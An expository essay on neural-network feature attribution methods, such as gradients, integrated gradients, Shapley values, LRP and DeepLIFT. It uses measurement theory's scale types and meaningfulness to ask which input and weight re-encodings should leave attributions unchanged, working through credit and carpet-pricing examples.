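# Which Invariances Should a Faithful Explanation of a Neural Network Satisfy?

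## Attribution methods, faithfulness and invariance

Feature attribution methods are used to explain what a machine-learning model does with one input. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to give each feature's share in the model's output. A bank might use one to see how far an applicant's income and past debts moved a credit score, and a radiologist might view one as a heat map over a scan. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

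A single method can also return two different lists for what looks like the same prediction. This may happen when the inputs are expressed in different units or when the same function is built from different weights. Whether that counts against the method depends on what the explanation should describe, and deciding that requires an account of the model.

### The model as a function, and what lies inside it

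Seen from outside, a neural network is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the input features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. The features might be the brightness of each pixel or a patient's blood pressure and age. Inside, the network computes its output in layers. With a single hidden layer the whole computation is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

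Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ is the hidden layer, and each entry is the activation of one hidden unit. This list is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and those axes are the network's hidden coordinates. Training sets the weights and constants. Large networks stack many such layers.

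### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would help users, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate that the output was good, but the highlights would not show what the model had used. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the attached explanation.

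Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They erase the features with the highest scores and check whether the output changes, or they compare the explanations of two models that make the same predictions. Each test relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that comparing two models assumes that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. This may not be true, since two programs can sort every list correctly using quite different procedures. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation simpler than the model can be strictly faithful, and they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

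Little has changed since then. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* that definitions of faithfulness differ and often lack mathematical rigour. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

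Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "reasoning process" is ambiguous. An explanation can describe what a model does (which outputs it gives for which inputs) or how it does it (the computation in between). A faithful explanation describes one or the other correctly, whether or not people find it plausible. The same description of what the program does is correct for both sorting programs, but each needs its own description of how it sorts.

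### Attributions computed from the function

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone moves by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's actual value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to show that the gradient and gradient times input can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a model predicts capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more in the second investment. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so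 most of the final capital comes from the first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while gradient times input measures the contribution of the whole amount.

Both methods fail where the function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the feature is plainly responsible for the output being 1 instead of 0. Their remedy begins with a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to compare the input under study; for pictures they suggest an all-black image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

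$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full change in the output. With several features, the attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

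Baseline Shapley also divides up $f(x) - f(x')$, by switching features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of each switch. The idea comes from the Shapley value in game theory, a rule for sharing a cost among players. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in a set $S$ have been switched. Then

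$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S}) .$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can give different attributions even for a very simple function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients attributes everything to $x_1$, which is the smaller value along the path from baseline to input, while the Shapley average attributes one half to each feature. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

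Conditional-expectation Shapley keeps the same sum and replaces the baseline with the data. The value of a set of features is now the average output over all cases that share the input's values on those features:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] .$$

This is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as Lundberg and Lee (2017) originally proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Because such averages are hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee offered an approximation that treats the features as statistically independent. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, note that practitioners usually use the version without conditioning outside tree-based models, so two papers that report "SHAP values" may have computed different quantities.

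The difference is easiest to see in a feature that the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) consider a model that squares its second feature and does not use the first. In their data, the pair $(5,5)$ is very rare, and the rest is split equally between $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The average output is therefore about 2.5, while the output for $(5,5)$ is 25. In this data, the second feature is always 5 when the first is 5, so conditional-expectation Shapley divides the gap of 22.5 equally between the features and attributes 11.25 to the unused one. Baseline Shapley attributes zero to it. The 11.25 is valid as a description of what one can infer from the first feature, but it would badly mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature.

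### Attributions computed layer by layer

Two further methods work backwards through the network's layers. The first is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the output value as a quantity of "relevance" and redistributes it from each unit to the units that feed it, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. Usually, each of those units receives a share proportional to its activation times the connecting weight. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. If they had contributed 4 and −1, they would receive 8 and −2. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, so several rules that give different results qualify.

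Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) developed DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The user runs the network on both the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ and records every unit's activation each time. DeepLIFT then passes the difference in output, $f(x) - f(x')$, backwards through the network. At each nonlinear unit, its basic rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input, so DeepLIFT also handles the flat example above.

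These procedures are closely related to the formulas, though they look different. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP gives exactly gradient times input when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs. They also found that DeepLIFT closely matches integrated gradients in most of their tests, though not in networks where activations multiply one another. The important difference for what follows is that any of the five formulas can be computed from the function $f$, with a baseline or a data distribution where one is needed, while LRP and DeepLIFT also need the network's layers.

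### Invariance and equivariance

Here, a transformation is a reversible rule that turns each input into another, such as moving every pixel of a picture one place to the right. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, define two properties a function can have under a transformation $T$. A function is invariant if its output stays the same, $f(Tx) = f(x)$. For example, a classifier's probability that the picture shows a cat should not change when the picture shifts by one pixel. A function is equivariant if its output transforms in the same way as its input, $f(Tx) = T f(x)$. For example, a program that traces the cat's outline should return the same outline, one pixel further right.

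Explanations can be invariant or equivariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and whose prediction does not depend on where the recording starts. If the explanation is a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction, shifting the recording should not change the list. An attribution over moments in time should instead shift with the signal. Explanation methods do not always meet these requirements. For one picture of a T-shirt, a transformation left a model's probability exactly the same but visibly changed the heat map from a popular method.

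In these cases the cat has moved, so the input really is different, while the model stays fixed. A re-encoding instead changes the numbers used to describe the same object and adjusts the model to match. If $T$ converts the old numbers into the new ones, the adjusted model $\tilde f$ satisfies $\tilde f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. An attribution method is invariant under the re-encoding if it gives the same list for $\tilde f$ at $Tx$ as for $f$ at $x$.

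### What can be rewritten, and what the user must choose

The most familiar rewrite changes how the input is encoded. A model that computes $C/10$ from a temperature in Celsius gives the same output as one that computes $(F-32)/18$ from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) made an even simpler change, adding a constant to the input data in a way that had no effect on the model. They found that the attributions from numerous methods changed.

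The hidden coordinates can change as well. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two axes of the hidden layer and leaves the output unchanged, as *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) describes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that when no nonlinear function comes between two sets of weights, one can go further and apply any invertible matrix to the hidden layer, then undo it in the next set of weights. The paper finds the same freedom inside the attention mechanism of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

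Every such change of axes is also a change of weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged; *ElliCE* (2026) contains the one-line proof. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists this rescaling among the well-known cases, along with swapping units and flipping signs, which works for some nonlinear functions, such as tanh. Some changes of weights preserve the function but do more than change the axes. A network with spare units may compute the same function in two different ways, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that training can reach either one, depending on the initial weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) treats the constant shift of Kindermans and colleagues as the input-side counterpart of such weight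 changes.

Nothing in the model determines the baseline, so the user has to choose it. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background, they use an all-zero image. For DNA, they use either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice can change the attributions substantially. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the baseline $(1,0)$. Shrikumar and colleagues observe that gradient times input also implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

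Changing how the input is encoded can also change what the baseline represents. A baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 in Fahrenheit and still represents the freezing point of water. If the user leaves the number at 0, the input is now compared with a day almost 18 Celsius degrees colder, and a different attribution might be correct because the comparison has changed.

Two attributions for the same prediction can conflict solely because of differences in the units used to record temperature, the numbering and scaling of hidden units, how the network computes its function, or the reference input. Which of these changes should leave an explanation unchanged?

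## When measurement theory calls a numerical statement meaningful

Long before anyone built an attribution method, psychologists had to decide which changes in a set of numbers matter. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. One held that a law relating a sound's perceived loudness to its intensity would be meaningless, not just false, until someone explained what it means to add two sensations. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped create the loudness scale the committee was arguing about, thought the real disagreement was over the meaning of "measurement".

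### Four types of scale

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale. Stevens proposed identifying a scale's type by asking how its values can change while the scale still serves every purpose it did before. Such a change is an admissible transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is admissible because both scales record the same facts about temperature.

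| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | $x \mapsto ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Order and relative size of differences |
| Ratio | $x \mapsto ax$, with $a > 0$ | Length, weight | All of these, and ratios |

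Each type allows only some of the transformations allowed by the type above it, so its numbers carry more information. Mineral hardness numbers give a real order, but the difference in hardness between 2 and 3 need not equal the difference between 7 and 8. Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit have equal steps, but their zero is set by convention. Only a ratio scale has a zero that is not arbitrary.

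Differences between interval-scale values form a ratio scale. In Stevens's example, dates depend on where a calendar starts, so no date is twice another, but one period can last twice as long as another. This matters for attributions that divide up $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in a model's output between the baseline and the input, because a constant added to every output cancels in the subtraction.

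Stevens used the classification to decide which statistics suit which data. The item at the median of a group stays at the median under any increasing function, but the item at the mean is guaranteed to stay at the mean only if the function has the form $ax + b$. Averaging ordinal scores is therefore improper, though psychologists do it constantly. Stevens conceded that the practice often gives useful results and that banning it would probably serve no good purpose.

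### Why a scale has the type it has

Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe a stricter school that developed after 1950. Its members agreed with the physicists on the British committee that the rules need firm empirical grounds, but denied that physical addition, such as laying rods end to end, was the only way to provide those grounds.

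On this approach, measurement begins with an empirical structure, a set of objects together with relations that someone can observe among them. For weight, a balance with two pans is enough. Write $a \succsim b$ when $a$ is at least as heavy as $b$, and $a \circ b$ for the two objects placed together on one pan. A scale of weight is then a function $f$ that gives every object a positive number such that

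$$f(a) \ge f(b) \iff a \succsim b, \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

A representation theorem shows that such a function exists if the objects behave in certain ways. The order in which objects go onto a pan must make no difference. Adding the same object to both pans must not change which side is heavier, and two copies of an object must outweigh one. We can check these conditions with a balance, but the theorem also relies on others that we can't check directly, such as that enough copies of a feather would outweigh an anvil.

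A uniqueness theorem then shows how much choice remains. Luce and Suppes give a short argument for a simple case. Suppose that a set of metal blocks all balance one another. Any scale $f$ must give every block the same number, $f(a)$, so a pile of $n$ blocks gets $n f(a)$. A rival scale $f^*$ gives the pile $n f^*(a)$, and

$$\frac{f(\text{pile})}{f^*(\text{pile})} = \frac{n f(a)}{n f^*(a)} = \frac{f(a)}{f^*(a)} ,$$

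which is the same for every pile. The two scales can differ only in their unit, so weight has a ratio scale. Here the scale type follows from how objects behave on the balance, and nobody has to stipulate it.

Other procedures leave more or less freedom in choosing the numbers. Reading an ordinary thermometer determines neither the unit nor the zero. Counting leaves nothing to choose, so it gives an absolute scale, whose only admissible transformation leaves every number unchanged. Ranking leaves more freedom than either. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) describes a person who ranks items by preference. The first item gets any positive number, a preferred item gets a larger one, and an item that falls between two others gets the average of their numbers. Any renumbering that keeps the order records the ranking equally well.

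### The definition of meaningfulness

Suppes raised the problem of meaningfulness in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959), where he looked for a way to exclude numerical sentences that nobody could show to be true or false because they lack units. The standard solution appears in Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*. A numerical statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. When a statement $P$ involves several scales $f_1, \dots, f_k$, each can change independently of the others:

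$$P(f_1, \dots, f_k) \iff P(\tau_1 \circ f_1, \dots, \tau_k \circ f_k) \quad \text{for all admissible } \tau_1, \dots, \tau_k .$$

In this formula the small circle means "apply $f$, then $\tau$". The independence makes the condition harder to satisfy. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms and is 175 centimetres tall has a larger number for height than for weight, but in metres the height is 1.75 and the order reverses. The order would stay the same if both numbers always changed by the same factor, but the units of length and weight can be changed separately. Statements that combine scales can still satisfy the condition. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, and if one person's index is higher than another's in one set of units, it is higher in all of them, because a change of units multiplies both indices by the same factor.

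The statement that one day is twice as hot as another is meaningless because it can be true in one temperature scale and false in another. Roberts and colleagues compare 80 °F with 40 °F. In Celsius these temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, so the first is six times the second. Converting between the scales changes $x$ to $ax+b$, and $(ax+b)/(ay+b)$ generally differs from $x/y$ unless $b$ is zero.

Roberts and colleagues mistakenly claim that "policy x achieves a 10% larger temperature decrease than policy y" may also be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. A decrease is a difference, so the 32 in the conversion cancels. For example, decreases of 1.1 and 1.0 Celsius degrees are decreases of 1.98 and 1.80 Fahrenheit degrees, and the first is 10% larger on both scales.

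A statement about a ratio of lengths is meaningful. If one person is 10% taller than another, then $f(x) = 1.1 f(y)$, and this equation still holds when a change of unit multiplies both sides by a constant. A meaningful statement can also be false. "I weigh 1,000 times what I weighed a year ago" is meaningful because it is false in every unit.

The third statement compares averages on an ordinal scale. On the usual scale of mineral hardness, gypsum is 2, calcite 3 and topaz 8. Two pieces of gypsum and one of topaz have a mean hardness of 4, while three pieces of calcite have a mean of 3, so the first collection seems harder on average. If we renumber calcite as 6 and fit the minerals between calcite and topaz into the remaining gap, the order stays the same, but the means become 4 and 6, and the second collection seems harder. Comparing the means is therefore meaningless, but comparing the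 medians is meaningful, and calcite has the higher median under either numbering.

A result that Luce and Suppes present about separate contributions is closer to the problem of attribution. Suppose that how much someone wants a reward depends on its size $a$ and on the delay $x$ before it arrives, and that the only observations are which combinations the person prefers. Under suitable conditions there are two functions whose sum reproduces the preferences:

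$$(a, x) \succsim (b, y) \iff \psi_A(a) + \psi_X(x) \ge \psi_A(b) + \psi_X(y).$$

The admissible transformations are $r\psi_A + s_A$ and $r\psi_X + s_X$, with a shared unit $r > 0$ and a separate zero for each factor. The statement "the size contributes more than the delay" is therefore meaningless, since a larger $s_A$ can make it true and a larger $s_X$ can make it false. Comparing changes is meaningful because the constants cancel within each factor. For example, we can meaningfully say that moving from a small reward to a large one counts for more than moving from a long delay to a short one. Even in this ideal additive case, comparing two contributions requires a reference level for each.

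### The football-number objection

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a comic story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, about a retired professor who sells shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low, and the professor consults a statistician, who averages them. The numbers originally in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The 1,600 numbers the freshmen bought have a mean of 50.3. Means of random samples of that size have a standard deviation of $16/\sqrt{1600} = 0.4$, so the freshmen's mean is ten standard deviations below the machine's, and the probability of such a gap by chance is below 0.01 whatever the distribution.

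The professor objects that shirt numbers cannot be added because they are not even ordinal. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws over a billion samples and finds only two with means that far from 54.3. Someone has evidently tampered with the machine, and the professor found this out by using a calculation that Stevens's rules forbid.

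Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord’s statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the numbers in the story are nominal only as labels for players. The freshmen's complaint is about the machine, and as evidence about the machine, the numbers indicate how far it is biased towards low or high values. They argue that this bias has an interval scale, on which comparing means is legitimate.

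The reply preserves Stevens's principle but makes it harder to apply. Nobody can determine the scale type of a column of data by looking at it, because the same shirt numbers are nominal for one question and interval for another. Likewise, a user has to know which property of the model an attribution's numbers are supposed to represent before asking which transformations the attribution should survive.

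### What invariance leaves open

Those who accept the definition disagree about how much it achieves. Roberts and colleagues treat meaningfulness as necessary but not sufficient for a conclusion to be relevant to a decision. They also require that the information be useful to the decision-maker and that it be collected and used legitimately.

Niederée and Mausfeld, in *Skalenniveau, Invarianz und „Bedeutsamkeit“*, a German chapter on scale types and meaningfulness, deny that invariance is even necessary. Suppose that yesterday was 11.2 °C and today is 10.0 °C. "The ratio of yesterday's temperature to today's is 1.12" has no definite truth value, since the ratio is about 1.04 in Fahrenheit, but the statement becomes true if we specify that the ratio is in degrees Celsius. Physicists likewise include the units when they write that gravity accelerates a falling body at 9.81 metres per second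 squared, because the number depends on them. Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, Dimensional Analysis*, makes the general point that anyone can rewrite a logically unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test so that it passes, by stating the constants that depend on the choice of scale.

Given these arguments, failing the test shows only that a statement depends on a choice its author has not mentioned. The author can either withdraw the statement or mention the choice. Whether the repaired statement is worth caring about is a separate question, and Niederée and Mausfeld say the answer depends on the scientific context. Few people, for example, have a use for ratios of Celsius temperatures.

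Passing the invariance test can also mean very little. *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness* (Suppes, 2006) reviews a book by the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens. Narens stresses that some empirical structures, including some systems for ranking events by probability, have no symmetries except the trivial one that leaves every object where it is. Every statement about such a structure is invariant under that one symmetry, so every statement counts as meaningful. Narens therefore adds a requirement of definability, under which a concept is meaningful if it can be defined from concepts already accepted as meaningful. Suppes agrees that such cases need more than invariance, but doubts that Narens's special term for "meaningful" is useful.

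Luce and Suppes describe a further complication, which arises when the same facts have two different numerical representations. Let $x \oplus y$ stand for receiving two goods together, and suppose that their value to someone is

$$U(x \oplus y) = U(x) + U(y) - \delta\, U(x)\, U(y),$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. With $\delta = 1$ and two goods worth 0.5 each, the pair is worth 0.75, or one and a half times as much as one good. But the transformed measure $V = -\ln(1 - \delta U)$ preserves the order of all the values and simply adds, so on that measure the pair is worth exactly twice as much as one good. Both measures are ratio scales. "One and a half times" survives every change of unit in $U$, and "twice" survives every change of unit in $V$. Invariance under changes of unit does not show which of the two ratios, if either, describes the person's preferences.

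### Where the admissible transformations come from

All these disputes depend on which transformations are admissible, and we cannot determine that from the numbers alone. For example, when thermometers recorded only the expansion of a fluid, any zero was as good as another. Physicists then discovered that there is a lowest possible temperature. This discovery reduced the set of admissible transformations by providing a zero that nobody chose, so Stevens thought that absolute temperature probably has a ratio scale. When temperature is measured from that zero, "twice as hot" is meaningful, though it is false of the two days above, since 80 °F is only about 8% hotter than 40 °F.

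Niederée and Mausfeld show the same dependence in a scientific law. Weber's law states that the smallest noticeable increase in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus, so $\Delta S = cS$. For lengths, this relation holds in every unit with the same $c$, whereas a rival law, $\Delta S = cS^2$, needs a different $c$ for each unit. Niederée and Mausfeld prove that, in this setting, invariance under a change of unit is equivalent to a claim that experimenters can test. If $b$ is the smallest noticeable addition to a rod of length $a$, then the smallest noticeable addition to two such rods laid end to end must be $2b$. Under the rival law it would be $4b$. Which law is right depends on people's eyesight, so rejecting the rival law because it lacks invariance would assume the result of the experiment.

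Zand Scholten and Borsboom warn that when a statistical test gives the same result under a class of transformations, this does not establish the scale type of the data. Similarly, when an attribution method gives the same result after a change of weights, this does not show that the change is irrelevant to what the model does or how it does it.

### Five kinds of statement that an attribution can support

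Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes building a measurement theory for AI that combines the representational approach with probability theory, the calibration methods of physical measurement and the statistical methods of psychological testing. Perrier wants researchers to specify, for every measurement claim, the objects it concerns, the number system, the map between them and a set of transformations. Some quantities are easy to classify: a model's architecture is nominal, its leaderboard position is ordinal, and its training time is a ratio quantity.

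This gives researchers a format for their claims and a programme of work. Perrier leaves open which scale type each attribute of an AI system has, calling this "a major theoretical challenge", and the classification includes no attributions. Anyone applying the test to attributions has to start with the statements people make with them.

Suppose that a credit model's attributions for one applicant are 4 for income, 2 for savings, 0 for postcode and −1 for past debts, which add up to 5. A bank might use this list to make five kinds of statement:

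- **Zero or not:** the postcode contributed nothing.
- **Sign:** past debts lowered the score.
- **Ranking:** income contributed more than savings.
- **Ratio:** income contributed twice as much as savings.
- **Share of a total:** income accounts for 80% of the change in the score.

The table applies some changes to the list and records which statements remain true.

| Change to the attributions | New list | Zero | Sign | Ranking | Ratio | Share |
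|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every entry by 10 | 40, 20, 0, −10 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Add 2 to every entry | 6, 4, 2, 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Square every entry, keeping its sign | 16, 4, 0, −1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Multiply income alone by 0.1 | 0.4, 2, 0, −1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Reverse every sign | −4, −2, 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

A change to the figures can preserve a stronger statement without preserving every weaker one. For example, reversing every sign, as might happen if a bank predicted default instead of repayment, preserves the ratio and the share but reverses the ranking. A share also changes more easily than a ratio between two features, because it depends on every entry. If only the figure for past debts changes, tripling to −3, income still contributes twice as much as savings, but its share rises from 80% to 133%.

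Luce and Suppes distinguish ratio scales that contain only positive numbers, like weight, from those where a true zero separates positive values from negative ones. Because the statement "past debts lowered the score" depends on the attribution's sign, it is meaningful only if the attribution is on the second kind of scale, and the zero has to come from something about the model or the comparison.

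The rows of the table that matter for a method depend on how its attributions change when the model's inputs and output change. For example, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the gradient's income entry by 1,000 and leaves the other entries unchanged.

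## What each attribution method assumes about the scale of its inputs

Suppose a shop uses a model to price square carpets. The model multiplies a carpet's area $x_1$, in square metres, by a rate $x_2$, in dollars per square metre, so

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 .$$

A carpet of 4 square metres at a rate of 3 dollars per square metre costs 12 dollars. For methods that need a baseline, we will set both the area and the rate to 0, which leaves all 12 dollars to attribute.

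The table shows five ways the shop could record a carpet's area, with the model adjusted each time so that every carpet keeps its price. The last four columns give each method's attributions for this carpet, first for the area and then for the rate.

| How the shop records the area | This carpet | Adjusted model | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
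| Square metres | 4 | $x_1x_2$ | 3, 4 | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Tens of square metres | 0.4 | $10\,\tilde x_1x_2$ | 30, 4 | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Square metres above 4 | 0 | $(\tilde x_1+4)\,x_2$ | 3, 4 | 0, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Square metres with a minus sign | −4 | $-\tilde x_1x_2$ | −3, 4 | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Length of a side in metres | 2 | $\tilde x_1^2\,x_2$ | 12, 4 | 24, 12 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |

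The second, third and fourth rows are affine changes, of the form $\tilde x_1 = c x_1 + d$ with $c$ not zero. The last row is a curved change, because equal steps in the side do not produce equal steps in the area. In the last two columns we carry the baseline, which means re-encoding it together with the input. In the third row, for example, the baseline area becomes −4, which still stands for a carpet with no area.

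### The gradient needs a unit, and gradient times input needs a zero

After an affine change the adjusted model is $\tilde f(\tilde x_1, x_2) = f\big((\tilde x_1 - d)/c,\; x_2\big)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial \tilde x_1} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}.$$

The shift $d$ has dropped out, so the gradient depends on the scale's unit but not on where its zero is. In square metres, the area scores 3 and the rate scores 4, so the rate seems to matter more. In tens of square metres, $c$ is 0.1, the area scores 30, and the ranking reverses. Both sets of scores are correct, since one extra square metre adds 3 dollars and ten add 30. But we can't say which feature has the larger effect until we decide how much area to compare with a one-dollar increase in the rate.

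The problem is smaller when all the features share a unit. If every feature is the brightness of a pixel, changing the unit divides all the gradients by the same $c$, so their ranking and ratios do not change.

A sign flip, $c=-1$, changes the area's gradient from 3 to −3. Areas aren't normally recorded as negative numbers, but the sign of many other quantities is a convention. A bank, for example, can record the same account as a balance of −200 dollars or a debt of 200 dollars. We can therefore interpret the gradient's sign only if we know which direction of the feature counts as positive. A nonlinear conversion multiplies the gradient by the slope of the conversion. With $x_1 = u^2$ and $u = 2$, that slope is $2u = 4$, so the gradient changes from 3 to 12 and the ranking reverses again.

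Multiplying by the input removes the dependence on the unit. An affine change turns gradient times input into

$$(c x_1 + d)\cdot\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} \;=\; x_1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} + \frac{d}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}.$$

If there is no shift, $c$ cancels, whether it is positive or negative, but a shift leaves the last term in place. Subtracting 4 from the area changes its score from 12 to 0, and subtracting 5 would change it to −3, so a shift can even reverse the sign. Kindermans and colleagues used this kind of shift to change the output of many methods.

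Gradient times input therefore makes sense only for features with a meaningful zero, such as area but not temperature in Celsius. An easy fix is to multiply the gradient by $x_1 - x'_1$, the difference between the input and a baseline that is transformed along with it. The score then stays the same under every affine change. In the third row, the difference is $0-(-4) = 4$, and the score is 12 again.

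### Integrated gradients and affine scale invariance

Integrated gradients has this repair built in. An affine change multiplies the distance from baseline to input by $c$ and divides each gradient by $c$. It also keeps the path straight, so the point a given fraction of the way along stands for the same object as before. Hence

$$(\tilde x_1 - \tilde x'_1)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial \tilde x_1}\,d\alpha \;=\; c\,(x_1 - x'_1)\int_0^1 \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,d\alpha \;=\; (x_1 - x'_1)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\,d\alpha .$$

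For the carpet, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path has area $4\alpha$ and rate $3\alpha$. The gradient with respect to area is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 over the path, so the area's attribution is $4 \times 1.5 = 6$. The gradient with respect to rate is $4\alpha$, which averages 2, so the rate's attribution is $3 \times 2 = 6$.

This property is called affine scale invariance. In the definition that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use, an attribution method $A$ has it if, for every change $T$ that replaces one feature $x_i$ by $c x_i + d$ with $c \neq 0$,

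$$A(x,\, x',\, f) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, f\circ T^{-1}\big).$$

Here $f\circ T^{-1}$ is the adjusted model, which converts the new numbers back and then applies $f$.

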